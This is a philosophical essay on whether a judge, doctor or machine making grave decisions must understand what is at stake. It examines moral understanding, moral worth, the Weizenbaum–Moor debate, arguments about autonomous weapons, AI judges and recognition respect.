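# Does It Matter Morally Whether a Decision-Maker Understands What Is at Stake?

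## The question and the terms it needs

A judge who sends someone to prison for ten years, or a doctor who ends a patient's treatment, makes a decision that can reshape or end a life. It seems natural to want whoever makes such a decision to understand what it means for the person affected. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether that wish is justified. Some hold that only the quality of the results counts, so a decision-maker with no understanding of the stakes would serve just as well if its results were as good. Others defend the *understanding requirement*, the claim that an agent making certain grave decisions should understand what is at stake, regardless of how good the outcomes are.

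Imagine two sentencers who give the same sentence in every case. One understands what ten years in prison means: the prisoner may miss most of a daughter's school years and a parent's funeral, and forget a trade. The other, which might be a machine or a person reading numbers off a chart, doesn't understand this. The two are *matched deciders*, meaning two imagined deciders who give the same verdict in every case, though only one understands what the verdicts mean. What, if anything, is wrong with using the one who doesn't understand?

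One answer is that nothing is wrong, because the defendant serves the same term either way and the sentence fits the crime equally well. Susienka (2026) disagrees in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. When a court imposes life imprisonment, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, Susienka argues that the person concerned deserves a decider who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. Susienka holds that this is true even if human experts agree that an AI system reached the correct decision.

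Real decision-makers never match completely, but the example works only if these two do. If the two sentencers had agreed only on past cases, a reader could prefer the one who understands because she will probably handle some strange future case better, and that is a preference for better results. So their verdicts must match in every case they could face. Even then, the sentencer who understands might listen better in court, or have an answer when the defendant asks why. These advantages are also results in a broad sense, and one can remove them by imagining that the two sentencers behave alike in court as well.

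### Five meanings of "understanding the stakes"

People who say that a decision-maker must understand the stakes can have at least five things in mind, and a decision-maker can have some without the others.

The simplest kind of understanding is *knowing the consequences*. A judge passing sentence knows that the defendant will lose his job and his flat, and will see his children in a prison visiting room. An actuary with good data might know more about these consequences than any judge.

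*Knowing why the consequences matter, and how much*, requires more than knowing what they are. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) describes a man choosing between two ways home, the quicker of which would injure a bystander. He could notice the injury, and even recognize it as a moral matter, without treating it as a reason to take the slower route. A sentencer could likewise list every effect of a prison term without seeing that any of them counts against imposing it.

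Another kind of understanding is *knowing what the consequences feel like*. Semler distinguishes a first-personal concept of pain, which includes what being in pain is like, from a third-personal concept, which people use when somebody else is in pain. A being with only the third-personal concept could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Most judges' knowledge of prison is somewhere in between. They have never served a sentence, but they have been lonely, bored and afraid, and they can extrapolate from those experiences.

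*Caring about the consequences* is different from knowing them. A sentencer might know exactly how bad ten years in prison would be and remain unmoved. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate about taking moral claims on trust, Hills (2013) discusses the philosopher Robert Howell's point that a person who learns from a trusted source that helping the needy is right may know it and still feel no pull to help. Hills answers that people who see for themselves that helping is right can also fail to care very much.

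The last meaning is *being exposed to the same fate*. A human judge could commit a crime and be tried for it, and a human doctor will one day be a patient and die. Susienka puts weight on this shared vulnerability. It fits oddly in the list because it isn't a state of mind. A judge could be sent to prison whether or not she ever thinks about it, so a person who insists on exposure is asking more about the decision-maker's situation than about what the decision-maker understands.

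Who or what meets the understanding requirement depends heavily on which of these it involves. Requiring first-hand knowledge of prison would disqualify nearly every sitting judge, whereas a decent database might qualify if only knowledge of consequences were required.

A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler arrives at roughly this definition after noting that other philosophers tie the term to having obligations, being answerable to others, or deserving praise and blame, and that a being can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A *moral patient* is a being that can itself be wronged or whose welfare counts morally. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent; an adult defendant is both. *Phenomenal consciousness* is having experiences that feel like something, as when a burn hurts. Philosophers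 distinguish it from access consciousness, which means only that information is available to a system's memory and reasoning. Knowing what a loss feels like requires phenomenal consciousness by definition, but it is disputed whether the rest of understanding does.

### Three grounds for the requirement

Even people who agree on what understanding is can want it for different reasons. One is that it may *make decisions better*. A sentencer who understands what prison does to people may be less likely to impose it carelessly and more likely to notice a case the guidelines did not foresee. This is a causal claim, and it could be false.

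Or perhaps a grave decision should be made for the right reasons, whatever its results. Hills uses Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the dutiful shopkeeper's act has moral worth. Hills adds a third shopkeeper who means well but gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. On her view, he acts rightly, but his act lacks moral worth because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right. A sentencer who hands down a fair term only because the chart prescribes it is much like this third shopkeeper.

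The remaining ground is that the decider *owes understanding to the person affected*, who therefore has a complaint if the decider lacks it. In all of Susienka's cases, the decider already has a responsibility to someone, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient, and fails that person by not understanding. This ground is easy to confuse with the demand for right reasons. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a patient who says she would rather have the machine decide. If the doctor owed her understanding, she can perhaps release him from that obligation, but her consent can't make a badly grounded decision well grounded.

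Comparing matched deciders is relevant only to the demand for right reasons and to what the decider owes. Since the two sentencers produce the same results, nobody can object to the one that lacks understanding because understanding improves decisions. If a reader's unease disappears when the results are the same, it was about results all along, but a reader who is still uneasy has some other objection and has to say what it is. The example cannot show whether understanding improves real decisions, because it assumes equal results. Remaining unease also does not settle what to do. It may reflect a *pro tanto reason*, a real reason that other reasons can outweigh, and a court might rightly accept a sentencer that lacked understanding but made far fewer mistakes.

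### Moral understanding as six abilities

Knowing why something matters is the most precisely defined of the five meanings. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills uses *moral understanding* to mean grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases, as distinct from knowing that it is right or wrong. She gave the details in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated them in the later survey. Let *p* be a moral claim and *q* the reason why it is true. To understand why *p*, a person must judge that *p*, judge that *q* is the reason, and be able to do six things in suitable circumstances.

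Suppose a nineteen-year-old drove two friends to a shop, believing they meant to steal cigarettes, but one of them threatened the shopkeeper with a gun. The prosecutor wants ten years for the driver. Let *p* be the claim that ten years would be unjustly harsh on him, and *q* the claim that he never knowingly joined in the danger that makes armed robbery so grave. Hills also needs a similar but not identical pair, *p′* and *q′*. Suppose a woman let her brother leave a bag in her flat, not knowing it held explosives. Then *p′* is the claim that a long sentence would be unjustly harsh on her, and *q′* is the claim that she never knowingly helped to endanger anyone.

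1. **Following an explanation of why *p*.** Defence counsel argues that the driver knew nothing of the gun. The sentencer sees how this bears on the length of the term and does more than tick a box marked "mitigation".
2. **Explaining why *p* in one's own words.** The shopkeeper asks why the driver got less than the others. The sentencer can tell her without reading counsel's speech back to her.
3. **Concluding that *p* from *q*.** Given the driver's ignorance of the gun, the sentencer concludes that ten years would be, or would probably be, too harsh.
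4. **Concluding that *p′* from *q′*.** The woman with the bag comes to court a week later. There is no car, no shop and no gun, and the sentencer still sees that what she did not know counts in her favour.
5. **Supplying *q* when given *p*.** An appeal court announces, without reasons, that ten years was too harsh on the driver. The sentencer picks out his ignorance of the gun as the explanation, and not his polite manner in the dock.
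6. **Supplying *q′* when given *p′*.** Told only that the woman's sentence was too harsh, the sentencer can say why.

Two features of this account are easy to miss. Nobody can understand why ten years is unjust if it is in fact just, so a fluent defence of a wrong verdict does not count. And the abilities ask for more than knowledge. A new judge might learn from a wise colleague that ten years is too harsh, and even that the driver's ignorance is the reason, and then be at a loss when the woman with the bag appears. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, which people acquire mostly by practice and seldom by being told. (Whether a person may nevertheless rely on someone else's moral verdict is a separate dispute.)

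Two of the six abilities on the list, drawing the right conclusion in the driver's case and in the woman's, are matters of reaching verdicts. The sentencer who does not understand reaches the same verdicts as its matched counterpart, so from the outside it will seem to have both abilities. The difference can only show in the other four, which involve explanations. If this sentencer can also follow and give explanations as well as its counterpart can, and really does judge on the strength of those reasons, then by Hills's standard it understands why the sentence is unjust, and the two no longer differ in moral understanding. Semler goes through the same six abilities and finds none that requires consciousness. Anyone who still objects to this sentencer must mean that it does not feel, does not care, or could never go to prison itself.

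Or they might reply that the list is incomplete. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong. She argues that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience in gaining moral understanding. The sentencing example gives her objection some force. A judge could pass all six tests on the driver's case without any idea of what a night in a cell is like, and many people would hesitate to say that she fully understood the sentence she was imposing.

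### Weizenbaum, Moor and the computer as judge

The dispute over machines began with a chatbot, ELIZA, and took shape in the 1970s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist's first interview. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, explains that Weizenbaum chose this role because the patient supplies the context in non-directive therapy, so the program could manage without stored knowledge about the world. Enthusiasts took ELIZA for the beginning of cheap electronic psychotherapy. Weizenbaum was astounded, which led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

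In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a critical review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, and that its intelligence must therefore remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. He allowed that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some might even be correct. But he thought they ought not to be given such tasks, because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This is close to the case of the matched deciders, since his objection applies even when the computer's verdict is correct.

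*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the relevant page of the book at length, and that page contains two claims of different strength about how permanent the bar is. The stronger is that the bases of a computer's decisions will "always and necessarily" be unacceptable. The weaker is that, since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". If somebody built a wise machine, only the stronger claim would still apply.

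Reviewers had trouble pinning down Weizenbaum's underlying argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because parts of human experience can't be described in language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the first premise was far from simple, since people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as when they vote. The same is true of parts of sentencing, where few defendants want the court to consider their accent or income. Angus was more sympathetic but complained that Weizenbaum describes the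 defects of calculation without ever explaining the kind of judgment that should replace it.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg was impatient with most of the book but persuaded by its argument that compassion and judgment draw on a knowledge of the world that comes only from a lifetime of being human. This argument is better than the general charge that machines are alien, because it is specific about what the machine lacks. Lederberg also noticed that Weizenbaum offers no objective criterion for recognising true understanding, a difficulty that remains.

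Weizenbaum's objection to machine psychotherapy is instead an argument about harm. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with such therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this image of human beings would do too much damage to human culture. Someone who cares only about results could accept this argument if the harm is real, so it does not support the understanding requirement as defined above, whereas the passage about judges does, if it supports anything.

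The philosopher James Moor replied three years later in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argues that Weizenbaum, in comparing computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An outsider who decides badly for lack of information may decide very well once informed. A visiting physician can know more about treating a disease than anyone in the village, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection might be very good at choosing the drugs for one. Moor holds that a computer's competence at a given task is an empirical matter, which we must settle by evidence and not by reflecting on what computers are. In 1979 he thought that, for most intellectual tasks, nobody yet knew whether computers would one day match people.

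For Moor, the sort of evidence that would settle the question depends on the kind of decision. Under *clear standards*, each decision, or each series of decisions, can be classified as correct or incorrect. His example is betting on horses, where a bettor is judged by his record of wins and losses, and it hardly matters how well he can explain his picks. Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions cannot easily be classified this way. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, so a critic has to look at the reasons for individual grades. Justifications matter more as the standards become fuzzier.

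Moor's example of a machine judged by fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. It applied more than 200 rules, each pairing conditions with a conclusion or an action, and could show physicians how these rules led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapies acceptable in 75% of cases, and the experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment. The standards in sentencing and psychiatry are fuzzy in the same way. Moor concluded that one could assess a computer judge by its justifications, which might conceivably be outstanding and even include a superb theory of justice. Weizenbaum had not shown that such a judge's justifications must always be unacceptable.

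This is a strong answer to the claim that computers are bound to judge badly, but a weaker one to someone who grants that they might judge well. Moor wants justifications as *evidence of competence*, and he is content to do without them when there is a good record, as with the bettor. A defender of the understanding requirement wants the decision-maker to grasp the reasons even when its competence is beyond doubt. The medical examples do not help much here either, because a patient mostly wants an antibiotic to work, while it is less obvious that a defendant wants only an accurate number of years.

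Moor did accept that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, since people judge everything else by those standards, including computer decisions. He rejected three general rules, that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves, that people make more competently, or that people cannot override. He thought each rule should be broken when doing so has much better consequences. Against the third, he imagined computers that drive cars far more safely than people do, with accidents soaring whenever a human takes the wheel. He also left responsibility with human beings. The computers he had in mind were by stipulation not persons, and could not be morally or legally responsible, so people had to keep asking how good the machine was and why it was better to use it.

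That limit leaves more room for Weizenbaum's view than Moor's tone suggests. If people value being judged by someone who understands, and value it for its own sake, then a court that hands sentencing to a machine that doesn't understand gives up something of value even when every sentence is right, and Moor would have to count that loss under his own method.

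## The argument that grave decisions must be made for the right reasons

### From the honest shopkeeper to moral worth

Kant's shopkeeper gives correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, so he earns no moral credit for it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly defines an action's *moral worth* as how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. She distinguishes this from the action's *moral desirability*, which is whether it is right and how good or bad it is. If one person gives money to Oxfam out of compassion and another gives the same sum because her accountant advised it, the gifts are equally desirable, but the compassionate giver deserves more praise.

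A man who is honest for money may cheat when cheating pays, but Arpaly argues that unreliability is not the only defect in the shopkeeper's motive. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit lead reliably to right actions. The shopkeeper in that world never cheats anyone, yet his honesty still looks accidental, because what attracts him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them fair. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a very good novel. If she is right, reliability does not make up for the sentencer's failure to understand what prison means, even if the sentences are perfect.

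Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends much the same view, that an act has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that justify it. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, contrast this with an older position, that the agent must do the act *because it is right*.

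Arpaly uses two cases to show that wanting to do right is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth. Ron, an extremist, would like to kill Tamara but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He believes that killing is wrong only when the victim shares his ethnicity, as Tamara does. So he does the right thing, and wants to, but for a morally irrelevant reason. The same is true of a judge who sincerely wants to be just and spares the young getaway driver a long sentence because the driver comes from a good family.

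The other case is Huckleberry Finn, who believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. Huck puts this down to weakness. On Arpaly's reading, he can't do it because weeks of talking with Jim on the raft have led him to see Jim as a person, and he therefore deserves praise for an act he believes to be wrong.

*Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) disputes this reading, arguing that Huck's case fits Kant's view because he acts from an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity. Other critics object that people who act on the reasons that make an act right, but without concern for rightness itself, still act rightly only by accident. In *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, Coates (2021) answers this objection by appealing to conditional reasons.

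Huck is a problem for anyone who wants to derive the understanding requirement from moral worth. He would fail Hills's test, since he can't explain why helping Jim is right and doesn't even believe that it is. If grave decisions need moral worth, and Arpaly is right about what moral worth is, then the decision-maker has to respond to the right considerations but needn't be able to say what they are. A juror with good moral sense could meet this standard without being able to explain the verdict. A fluent explanation wouldn't show that a person or a machine had met it unless the considerations in the explanation had actually produced the decision.

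### Two arguments about autonomous weapons

The most developed argument against machines based on these ideas concerns weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted an objection to such weapons that better engineering could not remove. They had in mind machines that could pick targets well but could not play chess or hold a conversation.

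Their first argument is about rules. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out its core in three steps, to which one can add a premise from just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is *codifiable*, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
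3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.
4. Those who make lethal decisions in war must be able to exercise moral judgment.
5. So machines should not make lethal decisions in war.

The second step has respectable support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that, however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment works from general principles at all. Purves and colleagues also have support from philosophers who favor rules, such as Mill, who thought that nobody could frame a rule of conduct that needs no exceptions. In sentencing, for example, the rule "Reduce the term if the defendant did not know about the gun" seems wrong for a defendant who took care not to find out.

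The first step is much weaker. Danaher pointed out that programmers don't have to articulate any principles if they have a machine infer them from a large set of sample cases. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, are even further from a list of instructions about whom to shoot.

McDowell was talking about principles that someone could state and then apply without further judgment. Billions of numerical weights are not principles of that kind, so a defender cannot simply reply that a trained model is still a program and therefore still a code. His view even suits learning systems fairly well, since people who cannot get their morality from a rulebook presumably learn much of it from cases. Purves and colleagues thought that their claims, if correct, would hold for every future version of AI, but the rule argument does not show that. A particular system may well have learned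 a poor imitation of moral judgment, but someone would have to test it to find out.

Their second argument grants that the machine makes no mistakes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to take a life should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes. On one theory the agent needs a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it; on another, the agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act.
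3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So a machine never kills for the right reasons, even if it kills only those whom a perfectly just soldier would kill.
5. So there is a serious moral reason against having machines decide whom to kill.

Machine learning is less of a problem for this argument, because the argument does not depend on how the machine acquired its dispositions. But the third step is harder to defend now than it was in 2015. It is easy to deny that a targeting computer takes anything to be a reason, but some systems can now discuss at length why a surrendering soldier should live. People dispute whether such a system has any belief-like attitude to that consideration, and pointing out that it is a machine does not settle the question.

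To support the first step, Purves and colleagues describe two soldiers. The *sociopathic soldier* does not treat harm to other people as a reason against doing anything. He takes no pleasure in killing, and he fights in a just war and obeys all its rules. The *racist soldier* hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When a state populated mainly by that group invades his country, he enlists, and he too kills only people the rules of war allow him to. Purves and colleagues expect us to be uneasy about both men, although neither kills anybody he shouldn't.

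The sociopath is the closer match for a machine. What disturbs us about the racist is the presence of hatred, and an autonomous weapon hates nobody. Unease about the sociopath is also harder to interpret, because a reader told that he will always behave well may not quite believe it. (Purves and colleagues assume for the example that such people cannot appreciate moral reasons; the evidence on psychopathy is mixed.)

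One objection is that armies contain some sociopaths, yet nobody concludes that those armies must disband. Purves and colleagues answer that foreseeing that a few will slip through screening is different from adopting a national policy of deploying large numbers of them. They make a similar point about a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy and so endorses their motives. Deploying autonomous weapons is also a policy, since no army acquires them by accident. A ministry that bought ten thousand copies of a sentencing program for its courts would likewise be adopting a policy knowingly, unlike an appointments board that occasionally fails to notice that a candidate is callous.

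Purves and colleagues claim only a pro tanto reason against using the machines, not grounds for an absolute ban. That reason could be outweighed, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than human soldiers. Danaher imagines a soldier of sound moral judgment who is slow, often misreads the scene, and selects the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. In every hundred attacks, the soldier hits fifteen more wrong targets than the machine. Purves and colleagues never say how much acting for the right reasons matters, but it would have to matter a great deal to justify those extra mistakes.

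Landmines are a good test of this argument. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers add sensors, so that the mine spares farmers and children and explodes only under enemy soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept that their argument raises a serious objection to the improved mine but not to the ordinary one, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the improved mine may still be better overall, because it can tell soldiers from civilians.

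Even as a pro tanto objection, this is hard to believe. If the army lays the mines in the same places, the sensors only prevent some deaths. An enemy soldier who treads on the improved mine would have died on the ordinary one, and it is difficult to see what new complaint he has. A defender might say that the soldier who lays an ordinary mine makes the only decision, and can make it for good reasons, whereas the sensors take over part of that decision. But it is unclear in what sense a mine decides anything if it has no beliefs, desires or intentions. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the whole argument as presupposing an incoherent idea of such weapons.

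If the weapon decides nothing, the reasons that matter are those of the people who use it. Burri (2018), quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, argues that the machines need not deliberate about morality as long as a conscientious commander sends them only into situations where they can identify people whom it is permissible to kill. But the commander may know nothing about the particular people who die, in which case nobody ever considers whether *this* person should. If that is a real loss, ordinary landmines involve it too, so the objection can't be that machines have begun to choose.

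### Do motives bear on what is permissible?

Most philosophers who reject the argument's first step do so because they think it confuses judging an act with judging the person who does it. In *Shoulds and Shouldn't's*, a review of a book by T. M. Scanlon, Gibbard describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant's motive is contemptible, but he does what morality demands, and nobody thinks he should have tortured the man because his reasons for sparing him were bad.

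Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) distinguishes the *permissibility* of an act from its *meaning*. The agent's reasons affect the act's meaning, and so how much we should blame the agent, but they rarely affect its permissibility, as Grover summarises Scanlon's position in a review of the book. Scanlon's hard case compares tactical bombing with a terrorist campaign that kills the same number of noncombatants. He argues that the difference does not lie in what the bombers and the terrorists are trying to achieve, although it seems to.

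In a 1991 article on self-defence, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. It would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and examining his intentions won't tell him about any of them.

The theory of moral worth does little to support Purves and colleagues. Arpaly herself quotes Mill's remark that the motive makes no difference to the morality of an act, though it greatly affects our estimation of the agent. Markovits thinks that reflection on moral worth can teach us which acts are right, because her account of moral worth fits badly with utilitarianism. But that conflict is an objection to a general theory of rightness, and it doesn't imply that an act becomes wrong when someone does it for a poor reason. And if moral worth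 is a matter of deserving praise, a machine's lack of it seems no more troubling than a thermostat's.

Purves and colleagues reply that the right intention is necessary for acting rightly, though not sufficient. They draw on just war theory, which has long required that a state go to war with the right intention, and extend the requirement to individual soldiers. They point out that we care about a police officer's intentions even when she is doing her official duties. Danaher doubts that just war theory's principles are beyond criticism. Caring about the officer's intentions is also compatible with Scanlon's view, since we may care about them in deciding what to think of her.

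A better reply considers the choice of whoever appoints the decision-maker. Thomson's pilot learns nothing useful by examining his own motives, but for an air force choosing its pilots, their reasons are facts about the people to whom it is giving the power to kill. Similarly, suppose a judge takes a bribe to acquit a man whom the evidence plainly required her to acquit. The verdict was correct, and convicting him would have been wrong, but she decided the case on grounds that her authority did not cover. A ministry that knowingly appointed judges who decided according to bribes could not defend itself by showing that the bribes always happened to favour the innocent.

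This seems to me too strong an objection to dismiss as a mere judgment of character, and Scanlon need not dismiss it.

The question is whether it is permissible to set up an institution, and the reasons on which its officials will act are part of what the founders are choosing. But this reply has a gap. Bribery is a bad ground for a verdict, whereas a machine without attitudes has no bad grounds. Extending the objection to machines requires explaining why it is wrong to give power to a decider that acts on no moral grounds at all. One possible explanation is that this fails to respect the people affected. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers, moved toward this view in a later paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Another explanation, specific to courts, is that a verdict needs a legal basis.

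### Verdicts that match the law without resting on it

In *Artificial Wisdom*, Davis (2019) assumes that machines will one day outdo people at every factual task, and so will describe the law, predict how people will apply it and frame persuasive arguments better than any lawyer. He suggests that human judges may have a permanent role even then, if three claims are true: legal practice requires moral judgment, moral judgment requires a first-person standpoint, and AI cannot have such a standpoint. He presents this as only the beginnings of an argument.

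The claim about legal practice is the most secure. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge interpreting the law must ask both how well a reading fits the existing legal sources and how well it can be justified morally. A machine that could not make moral judgments might excel at assessing fit but still be unable to assess justification. Legal positivists deny that the content of law ultimately depends on morality, but Davis notes that even they generally accept that judges often need moral judgment to apply the law.

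The claim about AI is much less well supported. Davis observes that scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the unified self seem incompatible with how decision-making feels from the inside, and that AI seems to be a product of science. But biology describes human beings in scientific terms too. If people can have a first-person standpoint that those descriptions fail to capture, then a similar failure in scientific descriptions of AI doesn't show that machines must lack one.

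Davis grants that machines will be superb at prediction. Such a machine could predict what a wise judge would decide and give the same verdict without making a moral judgment of its own. To explain what is wrong with this, Davis needs a reason for thinking that predicting a judgment is no substitute for making one.

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, offers such a reason. Afrouzi imagines a *syntax monster* in a universe where statistical patterns in existing texts determine every future text. The monster uses those patterns to predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written, and people let it judge in her place. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain arrangements of letters occur with certain frequencies in certain documents. That explains how the ruling came about, but it isn't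 even an attempt to show that Tom *ought* to pay. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away.

The monster would make a good economist, because market forecasts rest on correlations anyway. A newspaper could also print the monster's prediction of a critic's review without this problem, if nobody cared how the review was reached. The problem arises only where people expect a decision to have a *normative basis*, meaning that the decision-maker reached it from something that purports to justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.

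The monster's ruling will contain legal reasons, since it matches the human judge's ruling word for word. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that this is enough, and that we should ask an AI judge to give reasons that support its decision without asking why it reached that decision. Afrouzi replies that reasons supplied afterwards are not the basis of the ruling, whether they come from the machine or a bystander. He adds that in many cases no uniquely right outcome exists before the court decides. The outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it, and a process based on reasons is easier to defend than one based on letter frequencies.

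Afrouzi doesn't claim that the concept of law prevents the monster's ruling from being a legal judgment. A legal system could treat such rulings as binding, but he thinks it would be a bad system. This distinction seems right. A legislature can make almost any output legally binding, but if the law played no part in producing a ruling, the ruling is at best an accurate prediction of what applying the law would have yielded.

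Afrouzi applies this to every AI system, past, present and future, because he holds that they all work by correlation. He grants that a machine might be conscious and fully understand the meaning of its judgments, but he thinks it would still fail. The argument is most vulnerable here. He says that an AI which "decides" a case is really predicting what people will regard as correct. That poorly describes a program that beats the world's best Go player, since the program's moves can hardly be predictions of what people would play. More generally, how engineers train a system doesn't settle what the trained system responds to. If a system gives a shorter sentence because the driver didn't know about the gun, and such ignorance would have the same effect across the cases where it should, it is not obvious that "correlation" fully describes how the system decides. Afrouzi excludes machines with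 normative reasons as science fiction, so he partly assumes what he needs to establish.

Afrouzi's treatment of traffic lights raises a further problem. He says that the law demands that people stop at a red light, and that the light merely features in that demand. But a legislature could likewise require each offender to serve the term the machine prints, and might have excellent reasons to do so. Afrouzi would presumably answer that a traffic light doesn't work out what anyone deserves. That is a good answer, but it makes the objection depend on what kind of question the legislature gives the machine.

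Juries are the counterexample that worries Afrouzi most, because they give no reasons and their members may vote the same way for different reasons. He suggests that jurors decide only questions of fact, or that each juror's vote has a normative basis even if the verdict as a whole has none. He is not sure that either answer works, and concedes that the argument against AI judges may have to exclude jury trials.

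Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a weaker requirement than that decision-makers understand what is at stake. Afrouzi deliberately sets the standard low enough for any real court to meet. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least the right sort of answer to Tom's question. So does a sentencer who reads ten years off a chart with no idea what ten years in prison would do to the defendant.

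## The argument that the person decided about is owed a decider who understands

A sentencer who reads ten years off a chart has a legal basis for the sentence, and the sentence may be exactly right. The getaway driver could still object that nobody who dealt with him considered what those ten years would be like. His complaint is about how he was treated, which is not quite captured by the moral worth of the sentencer's act or the legal basis for the sentence.

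### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka gives this complaint its fullest statement. She starts from a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is the esteem people earn by their merits. *Recognition respect* is what we owe to anyone simply as a person, whatever their merits. A judge may have no esteem at all for the man in the dock and still owe him recognition respect. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

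1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision cuts to the core of someone's life, respecting that person requires a moral agent to *bear the moral weight* of the decision.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. So a person whose case goes to an AI system does not get the respect he has a claim to, even if the system's answer is correct.

To bear the weight of a sentence, someone must adopt it as her own judgment, apply it to a particular defendant knowing what it will do to his life, and confront those consequences. Susienka describes this as both an emotional and a cognitive state, and thinks that a life-changing decision "ought not leave us cold". So she wants a decider who knows the consequences, knows why they matter and cares about them. She also wants the decider to take responsibility, which is an act rather than a form of understanding. An official who merely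 reports a machine's output has not taken responsibility.

Writers on AI and responsibility usually worry about mistakes, since it can be unclear who is accountable when a machine makes one. In Susienka's cases the decision is clearly the responsibility of a judge or doctor, who fails to do what the role requires by handing it over to a machine, even if the machine makes no mistake. Susienka therefore treats courts and hospitals separately from weapons and self-driving cars, where there is usually no relationship like that between judge and defendant or doctor and patient, and often no time to think.

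Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she thinks they cannot take up a responsibility because they lack self-consciousness, emotions, a human body and the shared vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. Whether every future system must lack these things is an open question, but her second argument does not depend on the answer. She says that even a machine that could take up a responsibility would lack the obligations human beings have to one another. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people acquire many such obligations by taking on a role. A newly appointed judge had no special duty to the driver before her appointment. If appointing a judge can create that duty, Susienka needs to explain why appointing a machine able to carry it out could not.

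Susienka also complains that AI systems judge people as members of a group, by their postcode or what their parents did, when each person deserves a judgment about their own case. This is a fair objection to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and that, by her account, courts came to rely on far more than its designers intended. It is a weaker objection to a system that reads the whole case file. She also goes too far in saying that probabilities give no information about an individual case, since a patient learns something useful when a surgeon tells her the odds. Matched deciders respond to the same details of a case, so her complaint can't explain what is wrong with the one that doesn't understand.

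A more serious difficulty is saying who has disrespected the driver. If the machine is not a moral agent, it must be the people who gave it his case. But suppose the ministry adopted the machine after years of study, because human judges were sending too many people to prison for too long. Its officials thought hard about what prison does to people and acted on what they learned. On Darwall's account, recognition respect means giving proper weight in one's decisions to the fact that someone is a person, and these officials seem to have done that.

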